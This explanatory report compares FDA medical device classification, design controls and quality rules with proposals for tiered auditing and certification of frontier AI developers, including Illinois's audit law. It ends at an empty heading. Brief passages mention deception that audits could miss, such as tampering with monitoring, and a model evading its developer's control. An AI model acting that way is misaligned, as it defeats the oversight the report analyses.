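# Medical device design controls and the tiered certification of frontier AI developers

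## How medical devices are sorted by risk

The United States sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires more of manufacturers in the higher classes. Under tiered certification, developers of the most capable AI models would likewise have to earn a certificate whose requirements rise with the risk they pose. *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, relays a suggestion that AI policy adopt a similar risk classification, with premarket controls and disclosure for the highest-risk products. NTIA thought that premarket notification modeled on the device process could be instructive for limited-risk AI systems, but that it would probably create a regulatory burden, which could slow or even discourage development. Its discussion centered on what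 regulators see of a product before sale. Device makers must also follow rules on how they design and build their products, and a scheme for certifying developers would resemble those rules more closely.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legal definitions use computing power, revenue, or both. The bill text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) uses a threshold of more than 10^26 operations in training, while Illinois defines a "large" developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue, as MeriTalk reported. As of early December 2026, no US law provides for such a company to receive a safety certificate. The closest measures are an Illinois requirement for annual independent audits from 2028, described in the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and a California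 framework under which outside organizations can assess models for compliance with state law, according to CIO Dive. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, one of which would require approval before a model's release, but none has passed.

### The three device classes

In US law, a medical device is an article that is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease and that, unlike a drug, does not work mainly through chemical action in the body. FDA regulates more than 190,000 distinct devices, according to *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (Sarata, 2023), a Congressional Research Service overview. The agency has defined about 1,700 generic types of device, grouped them by medical specialty, and assigned a class to each type rather than to each device.

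A device's class reflects how much regulatory control FDA believes it needs for reasonable assurance that devices of that type are safe and effective. That judgment depends heavily on the risk to the patient or user and on the device's intended use. FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, which is intended to cut tissue. If the maker adds to the label that the scalpel is for making incisions in the cornea, the classification also depends on that more specialized use.

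An elastic bandage is a Class I device, the lowest tier. Its maker must follow general controls, which apply to every device unless FDA has granted an exemption. The company registers its factory with FDA each year, lists the devices it makes there, labels them properly, and reports deaths and serious injuries within 30 days of learning of them. FDA does not assess the product as part of registration. About 74% of Class I devices are exempt from premarket notification, so FDA does not review them before they go on sale.

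Electronic stethoscopes belong to Class II. FDA puts a device type in this class when it concludes that general controls are not enough but that it knows enough about the type to write additional ones, called "special controls". FDA's *Regulatory Controls* lists performance standards, patient registries, special labeling and postmarket surveillance as examples. Special controls usually apply to only one type of device. Most Class II makers must also obtain 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. At least 90 days before marketing the device, the company sends FDA a submission comparing it with a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The company must show "substantial equivalence", which means that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate and either the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy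 source, or different ones that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the characteristics differ, the company must also provide performance data showing that the two devices are comparably safe and effective.

The 510(k) route tests a new device by comparing it with an older one, called its predicate, and requires more evidence the more the two differ. A cleared device takes its predicate's class and can itself serve as a predicate for later devices. This arrangement works less well the further a technology moves from anything sold before. The 510(k) route is the most common form of review. Sarata reports that FDA cleared 3,173 devices this way in 2017, 82% of all the devices it cleared or approved that year.

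A silicone gel-filled breast implant is a Class III device, so its maker normally cannot bring it to market just by comparing it to a device already on sale. The maker needs premarket approval (PMA), the strictest US route, and must submit evidence, normally clinical, that the device itself is safe and effective. Class III, the highest-risk class, covers devices that support or sustain life, are important in preventing impairment of health, or may present an unreasonable risk of illness or injury, if FDA either finds the lighter controls insufficient or has too little information to tell whether they would be enough.

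Some device types do not follow the usual route for their class. Some Class II types are exempt from the 510(k) requirement, and some Class I types are subject to it. A few Class III types were on the market before the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which created the classes. If FDA has never called for PMA applications for one of these types, new devices of that type still need only a 510(k).

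### Where new kinds of device start

A device unlike anything sold before 1976 automatically starts in Class III, whatever its risk, unless its maker can show substantial equivalence to a type already in a lower class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, an economic study of the effects of FDA moving device types between classes, Rogers (2025) explains this default as a way to ensure safety while the risks are unknown. The default also covers many harmless devices, so Congress and FDA have provided two ways to move a device into a lower class.

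The De Novo request, which Congress created in 1997 and simplified in 2012, lets a company with a novel device of low or moderate risk ask FDA to place it in Class I or II from the start. The company must show that the device belongs in that class. If it proposes Class II, it must also draft special controls and explain how they would keep the device safe. The statute gives FDA 120 days to decide. If FDA agrees, it creates a new device type, and the device can serve as a predicate for competitors' later devices.

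The other way for a device to move to a lower class is for FDA to reclassify its whole type. FDA can start the process itself or respond to a petition, and it can also move a type to a higher class. Before a move in either direction, it must publish a proposed order with a summary of the evidence, hold a meeting of the relevant classification panel, and consider public comments. Rogers gives the examples of soft contact lenses, which moved from Class III to Class II, and ventilator tubing, which moved from Class II to Class I. Reclassification can be slow. The contact lens change of 1994 took nearly a decade, which Rogers attributes largely to FDA's reliance on proprietary data from manufacturers.

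### What counts as a recall

Much of the evidence on whether device regulation works comes from recalls. FDA uses the term when a company corrects or removes a marketed device that violates the law. In a removal, the company takes the device away from where it is used. In a correction, the company repairs, adjusts, relabels or inspects the device where it is. An FDA training presentation gives the examples of a field engineer fixing a problem with an MRI machine on site and of doctors monitoring patients more closely after an implant. FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* points out that the recall of an artificial hip does not always mean that surgeons have to take it out.

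FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* does not count market withdrawals, routine servicing or stock recoveries as recalls. In a market withdrawal, a firm removes or fixes a product over a violation too minor for legal action, or over no violation. In a stock recovery, the product has not yet left the manufacturer's control. Nearly all recalls are voluntary. The company finds the problem and proposes a remedy, and FDA then reviews the plan and assesses the hazard. The agency can order a recall if a company refuses, but has rarely needed to. The number of recalls therefore depends partly on how hard manufacturers look for faults and how readily they act on them, and a company with a good complaint system may report more recalls than a careless one.

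After assessing the hazard, FDA assigns each recall a class from I to III. The order is the reverse of the one for devices, so Class I recalls are the most serious.

| Numeral | As a device class | As a recall class |
|---|---|---|
| I | Lowest risk; general controls only | Most serious: a reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death |
| II | Moderate risk; general and special controls | Temporary or reversible harm possible, or only a remote chance of serious harm |
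| III | Highest risk; premarket approval | Least serious: harm to health unlikely |

The two scales use the same numerals but are otherwise unrelated. A device class applies to a type of product before anything goes wrong, while a recall class describes a particular fault. A breast implant with a trivial labeling error could be subject to a Class III recall, and a simple Class I device with a dangerous defect could be subject to a Class I recall. Companies must report a correction or removal to FDA within 10 working days if it carries the degree of risk that defines a Class I or Class II recall. For faults at the level of a Class III recall, they need only keep a record.

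### Reviewing the product and regulating the company

Clearance and approval each apply to a single device, which FDA staff review along with the evidence its maker has submitted. A device maker must also have a quality management system, the documented procedures by which it designs, makes, checks and corrects its products. FDA (2024) issued the current rule for these systems, which took effect on February 2, 2026. It covers design, manufacture, packaging, labeling, storage, installation and servicing, and most of its content comes from ISO 13485, an international standard for device quality systems. The rule replaced a 1996 regulation whose requirements FDA judged to be "substantially similar" taken as a whole, so experience under the older regulation is still relevant.

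FDA checks products and quality systems differently. For product review, the company sends its evidence to the agency before sale. Quality records mostly stay with the company, and FDA inspectors visit to examine them, either on a risk-based schedule or because of complaints or earlier violations. Premarket approval (PMA) involves both checks. A PMA application must include documentation of the company's manufacturing practices, and FDA may inspect the facility before approving the device. A Class III maker can therefore expect FDA to examine its quality system earlier than a Class II maker can, even where the written requirements are the same.

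Private organizations help oversee both devices and the companies that make them. Accredited reviewers can assess 510(k) submissions for certain low- and moderate-risk devices and recommend a decision to FDA, which makes the final decision. FDA also accepts certain audits of manufacturers under the international Medical Device Single Audit Program in place of its own routine inspections.

The quality rule and premarket review are separate requirements, and a company can fail one while meeting the other. If a manufacturer breaks the quality rule, the law treats its device as "adulterated", and FDA can act against the device and the people responsible even if no one has shown that the device is faulty. A manufacturer that follows the rule still needs clearance or approval for each new device that is not exempt.

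### Which devices come under design controls

Design controls are the part of the quality system that governs development, from planning and written requirements through testing to later changes. FDA's first manufacturing rule for devices, issued in 1978, did not include them. Congress gave the agency authority over design in 1990, after findings that faulty design had caused a significant proportion of recalls, and FDA added the controls in its 1996 regulation.

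The current text, section 820.10(c) of the federal device rules, settles who must follow them in a few lines. The design and development clause of ISO 13485 binds manufacturers of "class II, class III, and those class I devices" that the section goes on to list. The list has one broad entry, devices automated with computer software, and five narrow ones:

- tracheobronchial suction catheters, which clear the airways
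- non-powdered surgeon's gloves
- protective restraints
- manual applicator systems for radioactive sources
- radioactive sources for teletherapy, a form of radiation treatment

The list of Class I devices subject to design controls leaves out ordinary elastic bandages but includes any Class I device that runs on software, however low its risk. The section does not distinguish between Class II and Class III devices, so the same clause applies to makers of electronic stethoscopes and makers of breast implants.

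The quality system is therefore tiered mainly by a single threshold near the bottom of the risk scale, whereas premarket review changes at every step. This limits what we can learn from the device record. If Class III devices had more or fewer recalls than Class II devices, the difference might reflect premarket approval or the nature of the devices, but it could hardly be due to design controls, which both groups have. A certificate for AI developers that set different development requirements at each tier would also go beyond anything in section 820.10(c). A closer copy would apply one set of development requirements to every developer above a threshold, with separate and stricter review for the riskiest models.

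Above the line, the effort required still varies, but less formally. Each manufacturer must maintain a quality system "appropriate for its specific device(s)", and a company making a ventilator would be expected to do far more under the same headings than one making an electronic stethoscope. A few additional requirements depend on what a device does. For example, makers of devices that support or sustain life, whose failure in proper use could reasonably be expected to cause significant injury, must meet the traceability requirements that ISO 13485 sets for implants. FDA exempts some other device types from most of the quality rule, though their makers must still keep complaint files and general records. For devices between these extremes, the rule doesn't specify how much testing or documentation each one needs. Sarata notes that manufacturers decide which details of the framework their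 type of device requires, and FDA usually can't dispute those decisions until it inspects them.

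## What design controls require, step by step

Design controls grew out of an FDA study of voluntary device recalls between October 1983 and September 1989, which traced about 44% of the quality problems behind the recalls to the design of the device. Adequate design controls might have prevented those problems, according to FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996). The faulty products ranged from patient chair lifts to pacemakers and ventilators. A study of software-related recalls from fiscal years 1983 to 1991 attributed more than 90% of the failures to design errors, generally because the manufacturer had not validated the software before routine production.

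Manufacturing rules could do little about design faults. If a ventilator's drawings are wrong, a factory that follows them perfectly will make dangerous ventilators, and each one will pass inspection. FDA's *Human Factors Implications of the New GMP Rule* attributes 45 to 50% of recalls between 1985 and 1989 to poor design. According to the document, Congress was alarmed and asked FDA how it could enforce better design. FDA answered that it needed design controls or stronger manufacturing controls, and Congress responded with the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990.

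FDA classified the causes of these recalls itself. The figures support the conclusion that nearly half of the problems behind the recalls existed before production began. They do not show how often designs fail, or how many of those failures better procedures would have prevented.

The design controls took effect in June 1997. For the first year, inspectors noted failings but the agency took no action over them. The 1996 regulation set out the steps one by one, and the current rule keeps them all, dropping only a requirement about who must attend reviews.

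### Planning, inputs and outputs

A company can explore ideas and run feasibility studies without following design controls. Once it decides to develop a particular design, it must write a plan covering the work, the people responsible for it, and the other groups, such as purchasing or servicing, that will contribute. It must update the plan as the design evolves. FDA wrote that unsafe devices often came from informal development, in which nobody properly set or checked the requirements. It also advised manufacturers to document when research ends and development begins, so inspectors can tell when the obligations start.

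Design inputs are the physical and performance requirements the device must meet. Setting them helps keep a company from carefully engineering the wrong device. The inputs must address the device's intended use and the needs of users and patients, including reliability, labeling and interference from nearby electrical equipment. A designated person reviews, signs and dates the document that lists them. The company also needs a procedure for resolving incomplete, ambiguous or conflicting requirements.

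A company breaks the rule if its design inputs fail to address the device's intended use, even if it has a procedure for inputs. But FDA does not expect perfect foresight. Its proposed text required inputs to address the intended use "completely", and FDA deleted that word after commenters objected that no inputs ever could.

Design outputs are the drawings, specifications, labeling, production instructions and other documents that engineers produce in response to the design inputs. The engineers must include acceptance criteria and write the outputs so that someone can check them against the inputs. A specification for a "strong" clamp would fail this requirement because no test could settle whether a clamp met it, while a specified closing force with a tolerance would pass. The engineers must also identify which outputs are essential for the device to work properly. The finished outputs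 form the basis of the master record from which the factory builds the device.

### Review, verification and validation

The company holds formal design reviews at stages set in the plan. Each review includes people from every function concerned with that stage, along with any specialists needed, and the company records who attended, the date and which design they reviewed. The 1996 rule also required at least one reviewer without direct responsibility for the stage under review, because FDA wanted an "objective view." One small manufacturer objected that reviews catch coordination failures, which small companies do not have. FDA kept the requirement but let small companies tailor their reviews.

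In verification, engineers check that the design outputs meet the design inputs. They test, measure or analyze the design, or reuse data from earlier experiments if it fits the case, and they record the method, the result, the date and who did the work. Verification catches designs that fall short of their written requirements, but not requirements that are themselves wrong.

The company must validate the device by testing whether it meets users' needs and its intended use under real or simulated conditions. The final tests must use units from the production line or close equivalents. FDA distrusted prototypes because the people who build them usually know more about the device than production staff do, and work under better-controlled conditions. Companies also tend to alter a design to make it easier to manufacture. Under FDA's human factors guidance, test participants should represent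 the range of typical users, and validation should show that the company has minimized the potential for use errors that could injure a patient.

FDA argued that final inspection cannot prove a device safe, and that for devices with extensive software, even verification and validation cannot assure a proper design. This is why even low-risk Class I devices are subject to design controls if they run on software.

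### Production, later changes and the design file

In design transfer, the company turns the design into production specifications, following procedures that guard against copying errors. If someone mistypes a tolerance or leaves out a step, the factory will build a different device from the one the engineers tested.

Change control starts once the company has approved its initial inputs, and it continues after the device goes on sale. The company must document each change, verify or validate it, and approve it before putting it into effect. The effort required is proportionate to the change. For example, FDA says that a new process for sterilizing a catheter needs validation, but a chemical analysis may be enough if a company adds chromium to a steel surgical instrument. The company must also consider whether the change calls for a new 510(k) or a supplement to its PMA. Several commenters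 wanted to document only the changes made after validation and transfer. FDA refused, saying that a record of the design's history helps in investigating failures and keeps designers from repeating errors.

The design history file contains or refers to the records of all this work. The company keeps one file for each type of device to show that it followed its plan and the rule. Without the file, the company could lose the reasons for a design when the engineers who knew them leave.

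Inspectors can read the file, but the statute bars FDA from using design controls to evaluate whether a device is safe or effective. They therefore assess the company's methods and procedures, not the design itself. An inspector who believes a device already on sale is unsafe must report it to FDA's device center. A certificate for AI developers that copied this arrangement would cover how a company works, and someone else would have to judge its models.

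### How hazards become requirements

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. A company that follows it lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each, decides which risks are too high, reduces those, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

FDA described much the same procedure in 1996, when the standard was still a draft, and said manufacturers should consider both normal and fault conditions, including mistakes by users. It mentioned failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers work out what would follow if a part failed, and fault tree analysis, in which they start from a harm and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

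Each measure the company chooses to reduce a risk becomes a design input, so it needs a design feature and a test like any other requirement. Under ISO 14971, the company should first try to remove the hazard by design, then add protection such as an alarm, and rely on warnings last. It must also check that the measure has not created a new hazard. For example, nurses may start to ignore an alarm that sounds too often.

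The 1996 regulation mentioned risk analysis only under validation, near the end of development, when a redesign costs the most. ISO 13485 lists the results of risk management among the design inputs, so a company needs at least a first analysis before it settles its requirements.

### Software safety classes

IEC 62304, an international standard for developing medical device software, requires more work when a software failure could do more harm. It sorts software into Classes A, B and C, which are separate from device classes and recall classes. MathWorks' *What Is IEC 62304?* explains that no injury or damage to health is possible in Class A, and that a non-serious injury is possible in Class B. Class C covers software whose failure could cause serious injury or death. Developers have to write requirements and test the complete system in every class. Class B adds a documented architecture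 and checks on smaller units of code, and Class C adds a detailed design for each unit.

According to MathWorks, the software's class depends on the worst hazardous situation a malfunction could cause, after the company accounts for safeguards outside the software. A company can therefore lower the class by adding a safeguard such as a mechanical limit.

The three classes may soon become two. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a proposal to essentially replace Class A with Level I, and Classes B and C with Level II. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) reports that the new edition was still a draft in October 2026, and Critical Software, an engineering company, cites an official forecast of publication in early to mid 2027. If the proposal is adopted, the standard will have a single dividing line near the bottom of the scale, much like FDA's line for design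 controls.

FDA's quality rule does not incorporate IEC 62304, and a device's class does not determine the class of its software. For example, an infusion pump is a Class II device, but some of its software can be Class C.

### An infusion pump that delivers too much

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. Over-delivery is one of its main hazards, since an opioid overdose can stop a patient's breathing. The pump described here is hypothetical and its figures are invented, but the steps follow the rules above.

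Suppose the company's analysis finds three ways for a patient to get too much of a drug. The motor could run too fast, a nurse could type 50 instead of 5.0, or someone could take the tubing out of the pump and let gravity empty the bag. The company concludes that an extra 0.5 mL of the strongest drug would be tolerable. At its top speed the motor pushes 1,200 mL an hour, or a third of a milliliter per second, so it would deliver that amount in 1.5 seconds. The software that monitors the motor must stop it sooner than that.

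The company records its decisions in a traceability matrix, a table that links each hazard to a requirement, a design feature and the tests that check them.

| Hazard | Requirement | Design feature | Verification test | Validation | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Motor runs too fast | Stop and sound an alarm before 0.5 mL extra has flowed | Monitoring software cuts the power if the motor is too fast for 0.5 seconds | Force the motor to top speed and measure the extra volume | Nurses respond to the alarm on production pumps in a mock ward | Up to 0.5 mL extra; acceptable |
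| 2. Nurse enters 50 mL/h instead of 5.0 | Refuse any rate above the limit for the drug | Entry software compares the rate with a stored limit, such as 20 mL/h | Enter rates below, at and above each limit | Nurses set up production pumps from realistic prescriptions, with interruptions | Wrong rates below the limit get through; acceptable with training |
| 3. Tubing comes out and the bag drains | No flow once the pump door is open | Spring clamp shuts the tube when the door opens | Open the door with the bag at its greatest height and measure the flow | Nurses change the tubing on production pumps | A worn clamp may leak; acceptable with yearly replacement |

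In the second row, the pump could pass verification by refusing every rate above the stored limit and still fail validation. If two drugs with similar names are next to each other on the menu, a hurried nurse may pick the wrong one, and the pump will apply the wrong limit. The company would probably discover this only by watching nurses use the pump.

The monitoring software in the first row belongs in Class C because its failure could let a fatal dose through. If the company added a mechanical part that limited the flow to a harmless rate, it might be able to justify a lower class.

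Now suppose the pump is on sale and hospitals complain of false alarms whenever someone bumps it. An engineer changes one component of the monitoring software so that it waits until the motor has been too fast for 2 seconds instead of 0.5. The edit may be a single line of code, but the company has to revisit the first row. The motor at top speed pushes about 0.67 mL in 2 seconds, which is over the limit, so the pump fails when the company repeats the verification test. The engineer then tries a 1-second wait, which lets through about 0.33 mL plus whatever flows while the motor stops, and this version passes. The requirement has not changed, but the company still has to update the design feature, run the alarm trial with nurses again and reassess the residual risk.

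The second row needs less work. The entry software is a separate component, but it runs on the same processor, so the company repeats the tests of the limits in case the change has affected it. The trial with nurses remains valid because the screens are the same. The third row needs no new work because the clamp is mechanical, and the company records that reason. It must also decide whether the change requires a new 510(k). Anyone who looks up the component in the matrix can see the connection between the delay setting and the 0.5 mL limit, which an engineer looking only at the code would have had little reason to make.

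### What changed in February 2026

The Quality Management System Regulation replaced FDA's own design steps with those in clause 7.3 of ISO 13485, which apply to the same devices as before. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* confirms that companies must still follow them for devices in clinical studies. FDA reasoned in 1996 that a company that waited until its studies were over to start the process would be too late to benefit from it. The design history file is now called the design and development file. The plan must also include a method for tracing outputs back to inputs, which the design section of the 1996 regulation did not state explicitly.

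The rule no longer explicitly requires an independent reviewer. ISO 13485 calls for representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists. FDA said that manufacturers may choose whom to include, but it still described independent review as an important contribution to the process.

Risk management now applies throughout the quality system, including purchasing, production and complaint handling. FDA did not make ISO 14971 binding, so a company may use another method. The agency retired its old inspection technique on the day the rule took effect, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*. Inspectors now assess whether a company uses risk management effectively in its decisions, as an FDA presentation explains.

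Many companies have trouble with this part of the rule. In June 2026, an FDA official said that risk management is the most common reason the agency's investigators cite device makers over their quality systems, according to *Risk management systems should be constantly evolving, FDA official says*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The number of citations also depends on what inspectors look for, so it may partly reflect the agency's priorities.

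Inspectors can now see more records as well. Under the 1996 regulation, companies could withhold internal audits, supplier audits and management review reports. Several commenters wanted to keep that exception because they feared the reports would become less complete or less useful if inspectors could read them. FDA replied that other countries' regulators already had access to such reports, and that its own investigators could already see much of the underlying data. This reply addresses the complaint about extra work better than it addresses the concern that companies would write less candid reports.

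A certificate of compliance with ISO 13485 does not by itself satisfy the regulation. FDA added its own requirements, including one that manufacturers inspect labels before use. It kept that requirement because companies had recalled devices after automated readers missed label errors. The regulation adopts only the 2016 edition of the standard, so if ISO revises it, the new text will not bind US manufacturers until FDA amends its rule.

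## The case for certifying frontier AI developers in tiers

Supporters of tiered certification argue that much of the risk from frontier AI comes from how a company works as well as from any single model, that scrutiny should increase with the danger, and that companies should not be the only judges of their own safety. Each of the main proposals develops part of this argument, but none combines all three points in a tiered certificate for developers.

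Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of this argument in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want independent experts with access to confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. They argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because many important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They also think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of that practice in other industries.

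### Why examine the whole company

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still be wrong about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen.

A developer usually has many models, including research versions, variants for particular customers and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the flagship may miss the riskiest one. Even a single model can behave differently after the developer gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter, so an auditor's finding may be out of date within days. Combining safe parts can also produce an unsafe system. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window might still do harm as part of an agent that carries out long chains of actions. A developer might also protect its public service well but store the model's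 weights, the numbers that make it work, less securely. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards.

Auditors would therefore examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance. Hardware matters partly because a company that cannot account for its computing power may have trained or used a model the auditors do not know about. Governance includes who can approve a release, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff describe a culture of cutting corners. Much of this resembles what FDA inspectors look for in a device maker's quality system, but the auditors would also test the models.

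The argument about incentives is simpler. The people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release work for a company that wants to release it, and they may face pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Brundage and colleagues point out that government institutes in the UK and the US have found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. This is good evidence that outsiders notice things developers miss. However, the institutes were testing models, so their record is weaker evidence for the value of auditing a whole company.

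In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make a related argument that regulation should be triggered by a characteristic of the developer, such as its spending on AI research and development, rather than by a characteristic of a model or its use. The computing power used in training has become a poorer guide to what a model can do, since developers now gain a lot of capability in other ways. Some risks also arise before a company releases anything, such as when it uses a powerful model internally or fails to protect it from theft. A threshold based on the company would cover these risks while sparing small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose tiers, so their argument supports regulating developers but not grading them. Both are also listed among the authors on *Frontier AI Auditing*, though according to a note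 in that paper, being listed does not imply agreement with all of it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how deeply an auditor has investigated and therefore how much others can rely on the result. Each level includes the access allowed at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
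|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents and key staff | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of training logs; records of decisions and past incidents; interviews across departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
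| 3. High | Several years | Full access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; short-notice inspections of facilities; several independent audit teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods unknown to the people who designed the checks |

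Unlike device classes, which are based on risk, these levels describe how deep an audit goes. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The levels track risk only if someone decides that more dangerous developers need deeper audits, as the paper recommends in outline.

Level 1 would be the minimum for frontier AI in general, which the paper defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Level 2 would be a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. A footnote suggests that these could, for example, be companies that had produced a system within three months of the best at the time during the past year. The proposals mainly concern models whose weights the developer keeps private.

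The main reason to start at level 1 is that auditors can already do it. It matches the best of current practice, and some recent assessments have reached it. It also costs less than the higher levels. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, compared with $1 million or more at level 2 and several million dollars a year at levels 3 and 4. Where a mistaken audit would do little damage, they think the extra assurance of a higher level may not be worth the price.

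The case for auditing depends on examining the whole company, but a level 1 audit covers one system and accepts most of the company's statements without verifying them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that its conclusions are short-lived and reveal relatively little about the whole company, and that some other fields would not count it as an audit. A certificate based on level 1 would be open to most of the errors the paper warns about.

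This is why the leading companies would move to level 2. Auditors at that level would rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They would repeat a sample of the company's tests, compare its written rules with what staff describe, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers are using. They could catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but would still assume that the company was not actively deceiving them. In January 2026 the paper forecast that level 2 would be possible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

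Levels 3 and 4 depend on technology and institutions that were not ready. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor needs a reliable account of how the company has used its computing power, which is technically difficult to produce. Level 4 adds ways to verify the chips themselves, including destructive tests on samples to look for tampering. Auditors would also need to study valuable models without being able to leak them. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tested a secure system for this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. There are also organizational obstacles, such as the need at level 3 for someone other than the company to pay the auditors. The paper's tentative dates were early 2027 for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4, if large investments began soon.

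Even the lower levels need more qualified auditors than exist. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program with tiered certifications for auditors rather than developers. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, critiqued OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation. It found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including third-party audits, relied on evaluation methods and a supply of certified assessors "that do not yet exist", and that creating them would take years.

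### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois will be the first state to require audits of this kind. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Only "large" developers need audits, meaning those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting their affiliates. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

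The law covers catastrophic risk, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarizes as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

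From January 1, 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework must include the capability thresholds at which the company would consider a model potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it would then apply, and its methods for protecting unreleased weights. From the same date, the developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act and assess the internal controls it uses to comply. The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier model safety.

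The auditor's report must describe whether the company has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If the company violates the law, including by failing to have the audit done, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the requirement covers, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the embarrassment of a bad report might matter more.

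An audit under this Illinois law reports what the auditor found, and customers, investors and the state can draw their own conclusions. A certificate, by contrast, is a decision that a company has met a standard, and it can be a condition of doing business. Illinois will not require a developer to get a favorable report before releasing a model. If the auditor finds deviations, the developer has to disclose them and may be sued for violating the Act, but it does not lose a license.

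Each developer also partly sets the standard it is audited against, because it writes its own framework. An auditor checking whether a company followed its framework could therefore give a good report to a company with lenient thresholds. Device makers have less freedom because their design inputs must address the device's intended use. It is also unclear how closely the Illinois auditors will look, since the Act refers them to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which have barely begun to form for frontier AI.

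SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, a year before the Illinois requirement begins. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), these pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. The companies have until the end of January to set minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, so the auditors may start with few standards to audit against.

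Advocacy groups want the government to write the standards. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organizations cited whistleblower accounts and the summer's incidents with AI agents. They argued that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety", and that audits must be mandatory and independent. They supported binding standards for advanced AI in general but did not ask for tiers.

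### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy document from November 2026, proposes that the government decide how dangerous each model is. Its principle for dangerous technologies is "the more dangerous it is, the tighter the controls". It compares AI with nuclear facilities, which the Department of Energy sorts into hazard categories, and with laboratories that handle pathogens, for which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels.

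Several federal bodies, including the standards agency NIST, the national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies, would write a similar scale for AI. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. These bodies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with a plan to implement them. The proposal does not specify the number of levels or where the lines between them would fall, so it assumes that experts can sort AI risk into levels in advance.

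Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as supervisors already do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check during development whether the safeguards matched each model's risk. FDA inspectors, by contrast, mostly read records of work already done. The argument for resident examiners is that an inspector who arrives after an incident is too late to prevent it. The examiners would deal only with national security, not with content moderation or business decisions.

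The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Hashim and colleagues. They call it the strongest of the three frontier bills, but note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which they consider a very long wait given the pace of AI.

### What each proposal would put in tiers

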